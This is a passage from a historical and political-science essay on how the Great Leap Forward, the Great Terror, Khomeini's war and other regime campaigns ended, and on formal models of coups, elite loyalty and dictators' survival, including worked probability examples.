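In the older account, Liu and other moderates used the disaster to take control from Mao. Fan and colleagues follow this account, writing that Liu largely sidelined Mao after the conference. Some evidence supports it. Mao had given up the state chairmanship in April 1959, and after 1960 he left daily decisions to his deputies. At the conference several leaders criticised the Leap, and Peng Zhen, the mayor of Beijing and no relation of Peng Dehuai, said that Mao too had made mistakes.

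Mao's loss of the state chairmanship proves little about his power, because he remained chairman of the party and was strong enough to purge his defence minister a few months later.

Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun argue that Mao agreed to the retreat and stepped back by choice. According to Teiwes, in both 1958 and 1960 the party moved away from extremism only when Mao took the initiative. He does not think this reflects well on Mao and calls the 1960 retreat "a grudging giving in to what could no longer be denied".

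*Did Peng Zhen Rebel Against Mao?* (Torigian 2026) describes newer evidence from the historian Yen-Lin Chung's biography of Peng Zhen. Shortly before the conference, Peng Zhen and Deng Xiaoping wrote a self-criticism that took all the blame and praised Mao's leadership. Mao complained that they had treated him like a saint. On 11 January, Deng passed on Mao's instruction: "Do not fear to talk about my deficiencies." Peng Zhen made his famous criticism of Mao a week later, so he was probably doing what Mao had asked. Roderick MacFarquhar, a leading historian of the period who had interpreted Peng Zhen differently, told Chung that Chung's interpretation was probably right.

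This evidence explains Peng Zhen's speech better than Liu's. Liu criticised the Leap at length, and Teiwes thinks Mao resented the criticism. In *Speech Delivered At An Enlarged Working Conference of the Party Central Committee*, Deng (1962) said he fully agreed with both Liu and Mao, but he would probably have said so even if they had disagreed with each other.

The following summer is a better test of whether Mao's colleagues had taken power from him in January. Liu, Deng and Chen Yun had pushed the retreat further, and some leaders wanted to let families farm on their own. In August 1962, at a meeting in Beidaihe, Mao decided that they had gone too far. He blocked family farming and made class struggle a central concern of the party again, and Liu quickly complied. If Mao's colleagues had taken power from him, they should have been able to resist, or at least to try. Their surrender is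 much easier to explain if they had been using authority that he had lent them.

The return to class struggle also shows how limited Mao's agreement had been. He had accepted the emergency measures without accepting that the Leap was wrong in principle, and even his January speech had warned that class struggle would be long, complex and sometimes violent. But, as can happen in a strategic shift, he gave up the method while keeping his convictions. He did not try to revive the Leap, China went on importing grain for years, and the state kept its grain collections well below the 1959 level.

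Supporters of the older account can still ask why Mao needed the Cultural Revolution, the violent campaign he launched against his own party in 1966, if he had been in control all along. Torigian answers that Mao kept changing his mind and his deputies could not keep up. When officials promptly carried out Liu's orders, Mao began to fear for his control of the party, although they had no reason to think Liu was defying him. The leaders' behavior in 1966 supports this. Peng Zhen voted for the document that began his downfall, and later said he had still thought at the time that Mao was right.

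### What the retreat depended on

The failure of the Great Leap Forward was too large to hide. Officials could report false harvests, but the shortage became apparent when the grain had to be shipped. A smaller disaster might have stayed secret for much longer, given that local leaders in Xinyang concealed the deaths of at least a million people for months, partly by stopping refugees from leaving.

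The leaders also needed food, cities and a working state. They had not organised relief during two years of death in the villages, but they changed policy within months when city rations were threatened. The order to shrink the urban workforce came in August 1960, two months before Mao heard about Xinyang, which suggests that the leaders responded to scarcity before they responded to the scale of the deaths. The two pressures came so close together that nobody can completely separate their effects. Still, a government that could have fed its cities and army without the peasants' labour would have had much less reason to stop.

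Mao did not want the famine, and it gave him a reason to reconsider because starving people could not build the powerful industrial country he was aiming for. Mass death gave the Nazi leadership no such reason.

People's ability to evade orders limited the harm before anyone halted the Leap. Gooch found that rugged land protected people in provinces whose leaders strongly supported Mao, probably because the Leap was harder to enforce there. She estimates that a substantial increase in ruggedness would have cut the average excess death rate in Sichuan, Henan and Anhui from 8.2 to 4.7 per cent. This suggests the policy itself was deadly wherever officials could fully carry it out. She notes that Chris Bramall found no such pattern in Sichuan's counties and put more weight on the cruelty of particular local leaders.

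Bad information had a more ambiguous effect. It made the disaster worse and delayed the response, so a ruler with accurate harvest figures might have stopped in 1959. But he might instead have worked out how much grain he could take each year without emptying the granaries, and the policy could then have kept killing people for much longer.

The retreat ended the famine but left Mao able to start another campaign, the Cultural Revolution. Red Guards persecuted Peng Dehuai, and Liu Shaoqi died in custody. The campaign's leaders kept much of their power until Mao died in 1976 and his successors arrested his closest allies.

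## Exhaustion, a leader's death, and regimes that were not stopped

Mao gave up the Great Leap because China was running out of food. Stalin ended his deadliest police campaign in November 1938, although he faced no such shortage and nobody could force him to.

### Stalin calls off the Great Terror

The NKVD, the Soviet secret police, carried out most of the Great Terror under its chief, Nikolai Yezhov. In August 1937 it began its "mass operations". The largest targeted better-off peasants, criminals and other supposed enemies. Moscow gave each region a quota of people to shoot or send to camps, and regions could ask for a higher one. Other operations targeted foreigners and ethnic minorities. Under the order against Poles alone, the NKVD shot more than 111,000 people. Small boards, often three-man troikas, passed sentence without a trial. McLoughlin and McDermott (2002), in *Stalin's Terror*,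 put the death sentences of 1937–38 at about 700,000, more than nine-tenths of them from the mass operations. Gregory, in *Russia's re-Stalinization*, gives an average of 1,400 executions a day.

On 15 November 1938 the leadership told the troikas to stop hearing cases. Two days later Stalin and Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of government, signed the Politburo decree *On Arrests, Supervision by the Procuracy and the Conduct of Investigations* (1938), which abolished the troikas, prohibited mass arrests and deportations, and required a court or a prosecutor to approve every arrest. They also congratulated the NKVD on its work and blamed the wrongful arrests on enemy agents who had got into the police. They warned that the country still had spies and saboteurs to root out, by "more perfected and reliable methods".

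The killing stopped within days almost everywhere. But in Crimea the NKVD shot another 770 people on 28 and 29 November. Its regional chief, who had taken part in 553 of those shootings, was under arrest the next month for continuing the executions.

Historians have given several reasons for when the terror ended. Jansen and Petrov conclude in their biography of Yezhov, *Stalin's Loyal Executioner* (2002), that the ending "went quite according to plan". In September the Politburo had given special troikas two months to clear the remaining minority cases, a term that ran out in mid-November. In October it gave a commission ten days to draft the new rules. The decree came a month late because Stalin wanted the operations finished first. In Moscow, arrests had already fallen sharply after April. On this evidence, the terror stopped partly because the police had got through most of their list.

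The terror was also destroying people Stalin needed. The publisher's description of historian James Harris's *The Great Fear* suggests that the slaughter of officials threatened to make the country ungovernable. In his contribution to *Stalin's Terror*, Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin had used the purge to promote a new generation of party secretaries who owed him their jobs, and that by 1938 they could see that the NKVD might come for them too. They began sending complaints to Moscow. In October the young party secretary of Stalingrad wrote to Stalin that interrogators beat prisoners and kept them standing for days. The police had become unreliable in other ways too. In Ukraine, NKVD commanders made their staff record convicted workers and peasants as class enemies so that the figures would look right.

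Yezhov was convenient to blame. Stalin had been easing him out since April, when he gave him a second job running water transport, and in August he made Lavrentiy Beria, the party leader in Georgia, Yezhov's deputy. Yezhov chaired the commission that drafted the November decree. He resigned as NKVD chief a week after Stalin signed it and was shot in February 1940. Gregory says in *Lenin's Brain* that Stalin needed a scapegoat. That explains Yezhov's fate better than it explains why Stalin halted the terror, since he had little use for a scapegoat until he had decided to stop.

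Nothing suggests that Stalin had changed his mind about terror. In January 1939 he told party and police officials that the Central Committee had authorised torture in 1937, and that they should keep using it in exceptional cases. In the spring of 1940 the NKVD shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners on the Politburo's orders.

Yezhov's last months also help explain why nobody else stopped Stalin. Like the deputies who brought down Robespierre, Yezhov had good reason to think he would soon be killed, and he commanded far more armed men than they did. After his arrest he confessed to planning an attack on the leadership during the parade of 7 November. Jansen and Petrov dismiss this as drunken talk, and in any case Beria's men had arrested the commander of the leaders' bodyguard two days before the parade. Yezhov's subordinates acted separately. The Leningrad chief shot himself, the Ukrainian chief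 faked his suicide and fled, and the Far Eastern chief walked across the border to the Japanese. Stalin removed such men one at a time, and unlike the deputies, they had no assembly where they could learn how many others were afraid.

The Great Terror therefore ended partly as planned and partly because of a strategic shift. Stalin's closest thing to a vulnerability was his need for officials who could run the country. That need restrained him only because he noticed the damage and cared about it, and he could decide for himself how much was too much.

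### Stalin's heirs change course

Stalin had a stroke on 1 March 1953. His guards were afraid to disturb him, so he lay on the floor of his country house for hours before anyone went in. He died on 5 March. In the preceding months the police had arrested a group of Kremlin doctors for supposedly plotting to murder Soviet leaders, and many people expected a new purge. The three most important heirs, Georgy Malenkov, Nikita Khrushchev and Beria, had each fallen out of favour with Stalin at some point since the war, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Succession to Stalin*.

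Beria took charge of the police again and closed the doctors' case and other political investigations within about a week. On 27 March the government published an amnesty. Over the next three months some 1.5 million prisoners left the Gulag, the Soviet system of camps, colonies and prisons. Tikhonov, in *The End of the Gulag*, puts this at about 60 per cent of all inmates. In early April the government announced that the case against the doctors had been fabricated. The American embassy in Moscow, quoted in a CIA study, took this as concrete evidence of a break with the old regime, because Stalin had either approved the case or invented it. Time's *Purge of the Purger* also reports the end of a year-long purge in Georgia and price cuts on 125 kinds of consumer goods.

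The heirs also moved to end the Korean War. Armistice talks had stalled over what to do with prisoners of war. On 19 March, two weeks after Stalin's death, the USSR Council of Ministers (1953) adopted a resolution on settling the conflict, with draft letters to Mao and to the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung. A historian interviewed by American RadioWorks found the speed remarkable, because the new leaders were so worried about unrest that they were not sure the Soviet Union would hold together. The two sides signed an armistice in July. American officials later credited their hints about using nuclear weapons, the best-known of which came in May, two months after the decision in Moscow. Son (2025) likewise concludes that Stalin's death finally brought the communist side back to settle.

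Deutscher, a biographer of Stalin, forecast a break with Stalinism in an article he wrote hours before Stalin's death was announced. His friends were sceptical. He started a book to make the case, and the changes began before he had finished the first few chapters.

Korea is the best evidence of how much had depended on Stalin. The armies, allies and enemy were the same in late March as in February, but the policy had changed. The amnesty is weaker evidence. Tikhonov found that a deputy minister had proposed in 1951 moving 1.8 million prisoners from the camps into exile as workers, because the camps cost more than they produced. The plan covered almost the same mix of offences as the 1953 amnesty. But the ministry's own administrators rejected it, partly because they feared it would disrupt construction projects, and Tikhonov does not report that Stalin ever intervened. Still, exile fell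 far short of freedom, and only the top leadership could grant an amnesty.

Most of those released had been serving short sentences or had committed economic or military offences. Von Geldern's *Release of Prisoners from the GULAG* notes that Russian governments traditionally granted amnesties when a tsar died. Most political prisoners had to wait. Inmates rebelled at Norilsk in 1953 and at two other groups of camps over the next two years. A party commission set up in 1954 led to the release of several thousand political prisoners, but releases sped up only after Khrushchev denounced Stalin in February 1956. Stalin's heirs could cancel his current campaigns within days, but they took three years to face what his earlier ones had done, partly because they had helped carry them out.

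In June 1953 they also arrested Beria, the colleague they feared most, at a meeting, with the army's help, and had him shot in December. They had not dared to act against Stalin in decades, but they arrested his police chief less than four months after Stalin died. Beria controlled the police but lacked Stalin's authority, and his colleagues could still talk to each other. When they removed Khrushchev in 1964, it was safe enough to let him retire on a pension.

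### Why Mao's colleagues waited

Mao's death on 9 September 1976 removed the one person who could have launched another campaign like the Cultural Revolution. Unlike Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, it did not interrupt mass killing, because the Cultural Revolution's deadliest years were long past. The main surviving leaders of the Cultural Revolution were Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, and three allies who had risen with her in Shanghai. They became known as the Gang of Four, and they still controlled most of the national press.

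On 6 October three senior figures had them arrested: Hua Guofeng, the premier and Mao's chosen successor; Ye Jianying, the defence minister; and Wang Dongxing, who commanded the leadership's bodyguard. They invited Jiang's three allies to a meeting about publishing Mao's works, and guards seized each man as he arrived. Another team arrested Jiang at home, and no shots were fired in any of the arrests. The Gang's supporters in Shanghai had an armed militia and discussed an uprising, but they gave up within days.

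The plotters had soldiers and guards before Mao died in September, and they knew that the public disliked the Gang. In April, crowds mourning the premier Zhou Enlai in Tiananmen Square had begun protesting against the Gang. Mao blamed Deng Xiaoping, who had not organised the protest, and dismissed him. Arresting Mao's wife would have been a far more serious challenge to Mao. Hua owed his position to him, and Wang's men had the job of protecting him. According to a story later told in China, a general asked Ye why they did not simply arrest the four. Ye stuck up his thumb, to mean Mao, and then turned it down, to mean that they should wait until Mao was dead.

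Waiting was also safer. Mao was 82 and plainly dying, so the plotters only had to survive a few more months, whereas a failed plot could have got them killed. After he died, delay became dangerous because the Gang might act against them first.

Mao's mortality passes the vulnerability test. If he had been a healthy man of sixty, the people who made the arrests would probably have gone on waiting, even with the same guards. His death left them free to act, and they could plan around it only because it was foreseeable. The colleagues of a ruler whom nobody expected to die would have had less reason to wait and more reason either to submit for good or to take the risk at once.

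Mao tried hard to arrange his succession. His first heir, Liu Shaoqi, died in custody, and his second, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country. His eventual successor, Hua Guofeng, promised to uphold whatever Mao had decided, but could not make others obey him as they had obeyed Mao. Deng Xiaoping was back in office by the summer of 1977 and was the dominant leader by the end of 1978. Within a few years, most Chinese peasants were farming as families again.

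A succession can therefore fail because the heirs don't want to continue the leader's policies or because they lack the power to. Stalin's heirs had plenty of power between them but did not want to go on as he had, while Hua lacked the power to continue Mao's policies, as he said he wanted to. If Mao had been able to pass on both his aims and his authority, Wang Dongxing's guards would have had a new leader to obey on 10 September, and the Gang of Four might have kept their positions.

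### Khomeini accepts a ceasefire

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, a year and a half after the revolution that had brought Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini to power. By the summer of 1982, Iran had retaken most of the territory Iraq had seized, and Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, was ready for a truce. Khomeini refused. He presented the war as a struggle of Islam against unbelief and sent his army into Iraq to overthrow Saddam. The war lasted six more years. By the Iranian government's count, it killed about 200,000 Iranians, many of them young volunteers who advanced on foot against tanks and minefields.

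In 1988 Iran started losing ground quickly. Iraq had more tanks and aircraft, money from the Gulf monarchies, and chemical weapons it was willing to use. In April Iraq took about a day and a half to recapture the Faw peninsula, which Iran had held for two years. That same week the United States Navy, which was protecting shipping in the Gulf, sank or disabled several Iranian vessels. Iraqi missiles drove large numbers of people out of Tehran. On 3 July an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Americans said it was a mistake, but Iranian leaders feared the United States was about to join the war outright.

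Khomeini explained his decision in a 16 July letter to senior officials that became public only in 2006. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the force most committed to the war, had told him that Iran could expect no victory for five years. Even then, the commander said, it would need thousands more tanks and guns, hundreds more aircraft and the ability to make nuclear weapons. The prime minister had reported that the government was out of money. Other officials had said fewer people were volunteering for the front because they no longer expected a quick victory.

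Iran accepted the United Nations' ceasefire terms two days later. Khomeini told the public that the decision was worse than drinking poison. He said he had promised to fight to his last breath and was now submitting to God's will. The ceasefire took effect on 20 August.

Khomeini was vulnerable because he needed supplies that he could not replace. His letter suggests that he would have fought on if Iran had been able to find new tanks, money and volunteers as fast as it lost them. He also had to know that they were running out, and his commanders and ministers told him bluntly, which China's provincial officials had been afraid to do in 1959. The military also benefited from reporting the shortages, because a long list of what it needed made the failure look like the government's fault for not paying.

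Running out of means is different from losing the will to go on. Khomeini still wanted victory but lacked the means to achieve it. Stalin's heirs had the police, the camps and the prisoners, and chose to use them less. In 1945 the Nazi leadership had hardly any means left and kept killing with those it had, so exhausting a regime's means does not guarantee that it will decide to stop. In Iran, each kind of exhaustion contributed to the other. For example, when young men became unwilling to volunteer, Khomeini had fewer means of fighting.

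A regime that stops only because it has run out of means may start again once it recovers. Iran had a chance to resume its war with Iraq in 1991, when an American-led coalition destroyed much of Saddam's army, but it did not. By then Khomeini was dead and his successors had a country to rebuild, so they had probably lost the will to fight too.

The ceasefire ended the war without weakening the government's hold on Iran. In late July, an Iranian opposition group based in Iraq sent a small army across the border, and Khomeini ordered the execution of political prisoners who remained loyal to the group. Over the following weeks, officials hanged several thousand prisoners, including many leftists with no link to the attack. Hossein-Ali Montazeri, Khomeini's designated heir, protested and lost his place as successor. When Khomeini died in June 1989, a council of clerics chose Ali Khamenei to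 succeed him within a day, and the Islamic Republic outlived its founder by decades. Unlike Stalin, Khomeini left behind institutions whose leaders broadly shared his aims and could enforce them.

### North Korea

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, argues that war, resistance and the deaths of dictators have so far prevented any totalitarian regime from entrenching itself unchanged for more than a century or so. But the first such regime dates from 1917, so none has had time to last much longer than a century. The North Korean regime, which Kim Il Sung founded in 1948, is still in power.

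North Korea's regime nearly fell at the start. Kim Il Sung invaded South Korea in June 1950, and by October American-led forces had taken his capital and were advancing towards the Chinese border. China sent an army and saved him. Since then, his family has guarded against most of the things that ended other regimes.

Inherited rule helps a regime survive its leader's death. Kim Il Sung spent about twenty years preparing his son, Kim Jong Il, who was already running much of the state when his father died in July 1994. Kim Jong Un had little more than a year in public view before his father died in December 2011, and he was still in his twenties. Even so, no one arrested the heirs as Hua had arrested the Gang of Four. The elite knew who would rule next, and its privileges depended on the family. It also had more to fear from reform than China's leaders did, because if reform led to collapse,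 a richer and freer South Korea could absorb the country, and officials might lose their positions or stand trial.

Surveillance makes a coup or an uprising harder to organise. North Korea groups households into neighbourhood units of a few dozen families, each with a leader who reports on the others. Separate security agencies watch the army, the party and one another. An officer who wants to sound out a colleague has to assume the colleague may inform on him, if only to avoid punishment for keeping quiet. The authorities have also sent whole families to prison camps for one member's offence, so the risk to his children may deter even a plotter who is willing to die. In December 2013 Kim Jong Un had his uncle Jang Song Thaek removed from a meeting in front of the assembled party officials and executed four days later. Jang had often been described as the country's second most powerful man.

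North Korea's closed border makes it hard for people to leave and for outside information to enter. Somali Bantu families could escape their killers by walking to Kenya, and Cambodian defectors could form a government for Vietnam to install. North Koreans have much less chance of doing either. Nearly 3,000 reached South Korea in 2009, but only 67 did in 2022, after North Korea used the Covid pandemic years to add fences and order guards to shoot people who approached the border. The border has never been completely sealed, and traders still smuggle in South Korean television dramas, even though distributing them is punishable by death.

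Nuclear weapons deter foreign armies. North Korea first tested one in 2006, under Kim Jong Il, and his son has missiles that could probably reach the United States. But the regime had already survived for more than half a century without nuclear weapons. It had a treaty with China, and its artillery could shell Seoul. In 1994 the American government considered bombing the main North Korean reactor, and the likely casualties in the South weighed heavily against it. Nuclear weapons therefore added to an existing deterrent, although they also made the regime less dependent on China. The regime still needs its police because nuclear weapons can't stop a general from assassinating the leader.

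Exhaustion came closest to stopping the North Korean regime. After the Soviet Union collapsed, North Korea lost its subsidised fuel and much of its trade, and floods in 1995 made a food shortage worse. Careful estimates put deaths in the famine that followed at several hundred thousand to about a million, out of some 22 million people. Kim Jong Il's government fed the army and the capital first, accepted foreign food aid, and tolerated private markets it could not suppress. China's leaders had changed course in 1960 when hunger reached the cities and the state, but North Korea's leaders kept the shortage mostly away from the people who guarded them, and foreign donors covered part of the shortfall. The famine would have threatened the regime more if the regime had needed a large, healthy workforce to stay in power.

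None of these defences stops the leadership from changing its own aims. Kim Il Sung started a war to unify Korea and made reunification the central purpose of the state. His son kept that goal, but in January 2024 his grandson renounced it, called South Korea the country's main enemy and had a monument to reunification in Pyongyang torn down. This is an example of goal drift, a gradual change in what a person or institution pursues, and it happened even though the family kept power through two successions.

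## Models of why rulers can be removed

Every ruler needs helpers to govern. Kim Jong Un could renounce reunification in a speech, but he still needs officers to guard him and police to watch the officers. Political scientists have built mathematical models of what keeps helpers loyal and when they rebel. Most of the models assume that helpers are rational and care about money, power or safety, so they apply to a zealous regime only as far as the zealot's colleagues care about those things too.

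### The price of loyalty

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system with two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, the people who have some say in choosing the leader. W is the size of the ruling coalition, which the paper calls the winning coalition. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members, and the ruling coalition a few dozen of them.

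A leader can spend money on things that benefit everyone or on rewards for supporters. Suppose he has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person. If he needs 10 supporters, he can give them $100 each, and they will prefer the cash. If he needs 100, he can give them only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. The fewer supporters a leader needs, the less he has to care about everyone else. This helps explain how a government can let villages starve and stay in power, as long as the supporters it needs are fed.

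The size of the selectorate matters because a challenger may break his promises. Once in office, he can drop the people who helped him for others he prefers. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) works through a simplified version of the model, in which a defector has a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition. With $1,000 to spend, 10 supporters to find and a selectorate of 100, the challenger can promise each supporter at most $100. A defector has a one in ten chance of collecting it, so the promise is worth $10. The leader can match that by paying his ten supporters $10 each, which leaves him $900. With a selectorate of only 20, he would have to pay them $50 each. A large party full of ambitious juniors therefore lets a leader pay less to keep his senior officials.

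The model assumes that supporters are interchangeable and that their loyalty can be bought. A true believer might serve without pay, or leave over a point of doctrine that no payment could settle. The model also leaves out fear. The deputies who turned on Robespierre were more worried about being executed than about their incomes.

### Sharing power without a referee

Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* argues that a dictator is tempted to take more power at his allies' expense, and that they can deter him only by making him fear that they will overthrow him. No court can make him keep his promises to them, and either side may resort to violence. But a rebellion might fail, so the allies may let a small power grab pass. Each grab that succeeds makes the next rebellion harder.

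A dictator's allies can usually still check him, which Svolik calls contested autocracy. Occasionally a dictator seizes enough power to become an established autocrat, whom his allies can no longer credibly threaten. Svolik's examples include Stalin after his purges and Mao after 1958. Robespierre fell during the dangerous stage in between, which Koga (2013) describes in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*. Purging strong rivals may provoke an immediate coup, but a ruler who survives the purge is safer afterwards.

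Regular meetings can make power-sharing more stable. In a model by Roger Myerson, which Gehlbach and colleagues summarise, a ruler needs work from several supporters and promises to pay them later. If the supporters never meet, he can cheat one and still rely on the rest, but if they sit on a council together, they would all find out and could abandon him together. A ruler of middling strength may therefore gain by creating a council that could remove him, because people will not work for him unless they trust him to pay. A very strong ruler does not need one, since each supporter does better by serving him however he treats the others. Boix and Svolik (2009) similarly conclude that such bodies work only while the ruler's allies could credibly rebel, and that rulers abandon them once the balance of power shifts far enough in their favour.

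Allies may also protect a ruler they fear. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, any group with more total power than the others can expel them, but its members may then turn on each other. Suppose three men have power of 3, 4 and 5. The two weakest could expel the strongest, but the man with 3 refuses because the man with 4 would then expel him. All three stay. If a man with power of 10 joins them, the original three have a combined power of 12, so they expel him and remain safe from one another. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to the fall of Beria in 1953.

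If we add a fifth man with power of 20 to stand for Stalin, the other four have 22 between them, which is enough to expel him. But the man with 10 knows he would be expelled next, so he refuses to join the others, and the fifth man stays. Nobody can measure Beria's power on such a scale, so the example shows only that this kind of stand-off is possible. It does fit the order of events, since Beria's colleagues moved against him only after Stalin died.

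### How dictators lose office

Svolik found 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could establish what happened to 303 of them:

| Who or what removed the leader | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| An assassin | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

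Svolik uses "coup" for any removal by insiders from the dictator's inner circle, the government or the security forces, including the bloodless removal of Khrushchev. He left out natural deaths and regular successions, so neither Stalin nor Mao is in his table. He also counted only successful removals, so the table does not show how often plots succeed.

*The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell, 2018) classifies the exits of 773 non-democratic leaders who held power between 1950 and 2016. Of these exits, 270 were forced removals. In 102 of them, members of the regime replaced the leader and kept the regime, and in another 66 a coup replaced the regime as well. Insiders therefore account for 38 per cent of forced removals, or 62 per cent if the coups that replaced the regime are included. Svolik's two-thirds depends on a broad definition of an insider, but on either count insiders removed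 more leaders than rebels, protesters, assassins or foreign powers did.

Most of these men were ordinary dictators, so the counts are a poor guide to zealots. Several of the worst zealots had become established autocrats, and Svolik expects such men to leave office for reasons that have little to do with their allies. His examples are Saddam Hussein, who fell to a foreign army, Muammar Qaddafi, who fell to an uprising, and Stalin, who died after a stroke.

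### When an insider joins a coup

Suppose some plotters need one more general, and they will act only if he joins. If he does, he survives with probability q, the chance that the coup succeeds. If he refuses, there is no coup, and he survives with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance that the ruler purges him anyway. If he cares only about survival, he joins when

q > 1 − p

Suppose a ruler's colleague expects to be purged with probability p if he does nothing, and with certainty if he joins a coup that fails. If p is 0.1, joining makes him safer only if the coup has a better than 90 per cent chance of success. If p is 0.5, anything better than an even chance is enough. A ruler who frightens his colleagues more can therefore make a risky coup look sensible to them.

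Suppose a ruler has ten colleagues and plans to purge two. If he names them, those two have nothing to lose by joining a coup. If each of the other eight puts his own risk of being purged at 5 per cent, he will want the coup to have a 95 per cent chance of success before he joins. If the ruler keeps the names to himself and all ten judge the risk correctly, each puts it at 20 per cent and wants an 80 per cent chance of success. But people with something to hide tend to fear the worst. If each puts his own risk at 50 per cent, their estimates add up to five victims, although the ruler plans only two, and all ten will join a coup that has a better than even chance. Robespierre's refusal to name names probably had this effect on deputies with doubtful records.

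The chance of success also depends on how many people join. Suppose each of the ten adds 0.1 to q, and each thinks his own risk is 0.5. Six men acting together have a 0.6 chance, which is better than waiting, but a man acting alone has only a 0.1 chance and is better off keeping quiet. Fear makes a revolt possible, but each man must also expect the others to act. Gehlbach and colleagues describe how such expectations can spread in public. A few bold dissidents protest first, their example encourages slightly more cautious people, and each new group makes protest safer for the next, a process that can take minutes in a hall full of shouting deputies.

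The example leaves out rewards for joining and the difference between being fired and being killed. It also ignores the general's family, so it understates the odds of success he would want in a country like North Korea, where his relatives could be punished too.

### Free-riding and informers

The general had a strong reason to join because the coup depended on him. Suppose instead that the coup will go ahead with or without him, and that its chance of success is 0.7 if he joins and 0.6 if he doesn't. p is still 0.5. If he stays at home, he is safe if the coup succeeds and has a 0.5 chance of surviving if it fails, so his overall chance of survival is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If he joins, he survives only if the coup succeeds, which has a 0.7 chance, so he stays at home.

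Soldiers and officials who want a ruler removed may free-ride, leaving others to take the risks of a coup that would benefit them all. If enough of them do this, there is no coup. The temptation grows with the number of people who could act. Among autocracies since 1946, soldiers attempted fewer coups where the ruling party was strong, and party officials attempted fewer where the army was strong. Free-riding would produce this pattern, but so could mistrust between soldiers and officials.

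*Institutions as Signals* describes how dictators in a crisis bring more people into the coalition, so that each potential plotter has less relative power. Under the selectorate model, a ruler would instead keep the coalition small, because a smaller coalition costs less to pay. A ruler has to weigh the cost of paying more supporters against the danger that a small group of them could easily organise against him.

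Secret police protect a ruler mainly by keeping q, a plot's chance of success, low. If each person the plotters approach has a 10 per cent chance of informing on them, the plot stays secret through five approaches with probability 0.59, through ten with probability 0.35 and through twenty with probability 0.12. Even if the coup were certain to succeed once it began, a plot that needed twenty approaches would make sense only to someone whose risk of being purged was above 0.88. Yezhov's risk in the autumn of 1938 was probably higher, but Beria's men already surrounded him, so his chance of success was close to zero.

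A ruler who relies on armed police for repression also gives them the means to overthrow him. He can set a second agency to watch the first, but then he depends on the second. He could escape this problem only if his enforcers had no interests of their own, as some writers expect of AI systems.

### Rulers who took power by force

Every dictator claims to be strong, so a would-be plotter learns little from parades and rigged elections. Sudduth and Bell argue that a leader who has just overthrown a whole regime has given better evidence of strength. They estimate that leaders who came to power through a rebellion, a mass protest or a regime-changing coup were three to five times less likely to be forced out than those who emerged from a leadership reshuffle. In terms of the coup example, rivals expect q to be low because everyone has seen the leader's supporters win a fight.

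This protection wears off after about eight or nine years, as old supporters drift away and rulers make new alliances. It also works mainly against people who would have to beat the leader's supporters in the open. Assassins, foreign armies and colleagues inside the regime were, on the whole, as much of a threat to these leaders as to others. When Sudduth and Bell separated rebels and protest leaders from coup leaders, the rebels and protest leaders did look safer from their own colleagues in the early years, but the data included only 31 of them.

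Revolutionary leaders might plausibly be safer from their colleagues than other rulers are. In *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, Kim (2016) argues that years of armed struggle leave a leader with a disciplined and loyal organisation, and that he then rebuilds the army and police around it. Using data from 1955 to 2004, Kim found that revolutionary leaders were more likely than others to begin a mass killing, and that the risk remained higher after ten to twenty-five years in power. The increase was significant only for leaders whose ideology excluded some group from the nation. If Kim is right, subordinates tend to be least likely to stop a leader when he is among those most willing to kill on a large scale.

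Cambodia fits this model fairly well. The Khmer Rouge had won a civil war, and they crushed the mutiny of 1978 even though the purges had given their own soldiers strong reasons to rebel. Vietnam's army overthrew them anyway. Robespierre was also a revolutionary, but he had no comparable organisation.

Revolutionary regimes also last longer than others after their founders have gone. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Why Social Revolutions Produce Durable Authoritarianism* (2022), found that the annual breakdown rate of such regimes was barely a fifth that of other autocracies. According to The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020), revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average, compared with about 15 for other autocracies.

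### Small yearly risks over many years

If a ruler or regime has the same chance h of falling each year, it lasts t years with probability (1 − h)^t. The probability of lasting 50 years is about 0.08 if h is 5 per cent, 0.61 if it is 1 per cent, and 0.95 if it is 0.1 per cent. A ruler can therefore be very likely to survive this year and still be unlikely to last half a century.

An ordinary autocracy's average life of 15 years implies a risk of falling of about 6.7 per cent a year and roughly a 3 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. A regime with a fifth of that risk has about an even chance of lasting that long. A fifth of the risk should also mean five times the average life, but in the published figures revolutionary regimes lasted less than three times as long. One likely reason is that many of them are still in power, so their lives so far understate how long they will last. The yearly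 risk may also change as a regime ages.

The risks to a ruler add up. Suppose he faces a 3 per cent yearly risk from insiders, 1 per cent from foreign armies and 1 per cent from illness, or about 5 per cent in all. If he eliminates the risk from insiders, the remaining 2 per cent a year still leaves him only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. To cut the total yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, he would have to deal with almost every danger at once. No human ruler can do this, because even in a rich country a man of seventy has about a 2 per cent chance of dying within a year.

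Uncertainty about a regime's yearly risk of losing power makes very long rule more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose half of all regimes have a yearly risk of 5 per cent and half have 0.1 per cent. About 51 per cent of them would last 50 years, and more than nine in ten of those survivors would be the lower-risk kind. Applying the average risk of about 2.5 per cent to every regime would put the chance of lasting that long at only 27 per cent. An estimate that pooled all past regimes would therefore badly underestimate how long the most durable ones could last.

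### Numbers against quality

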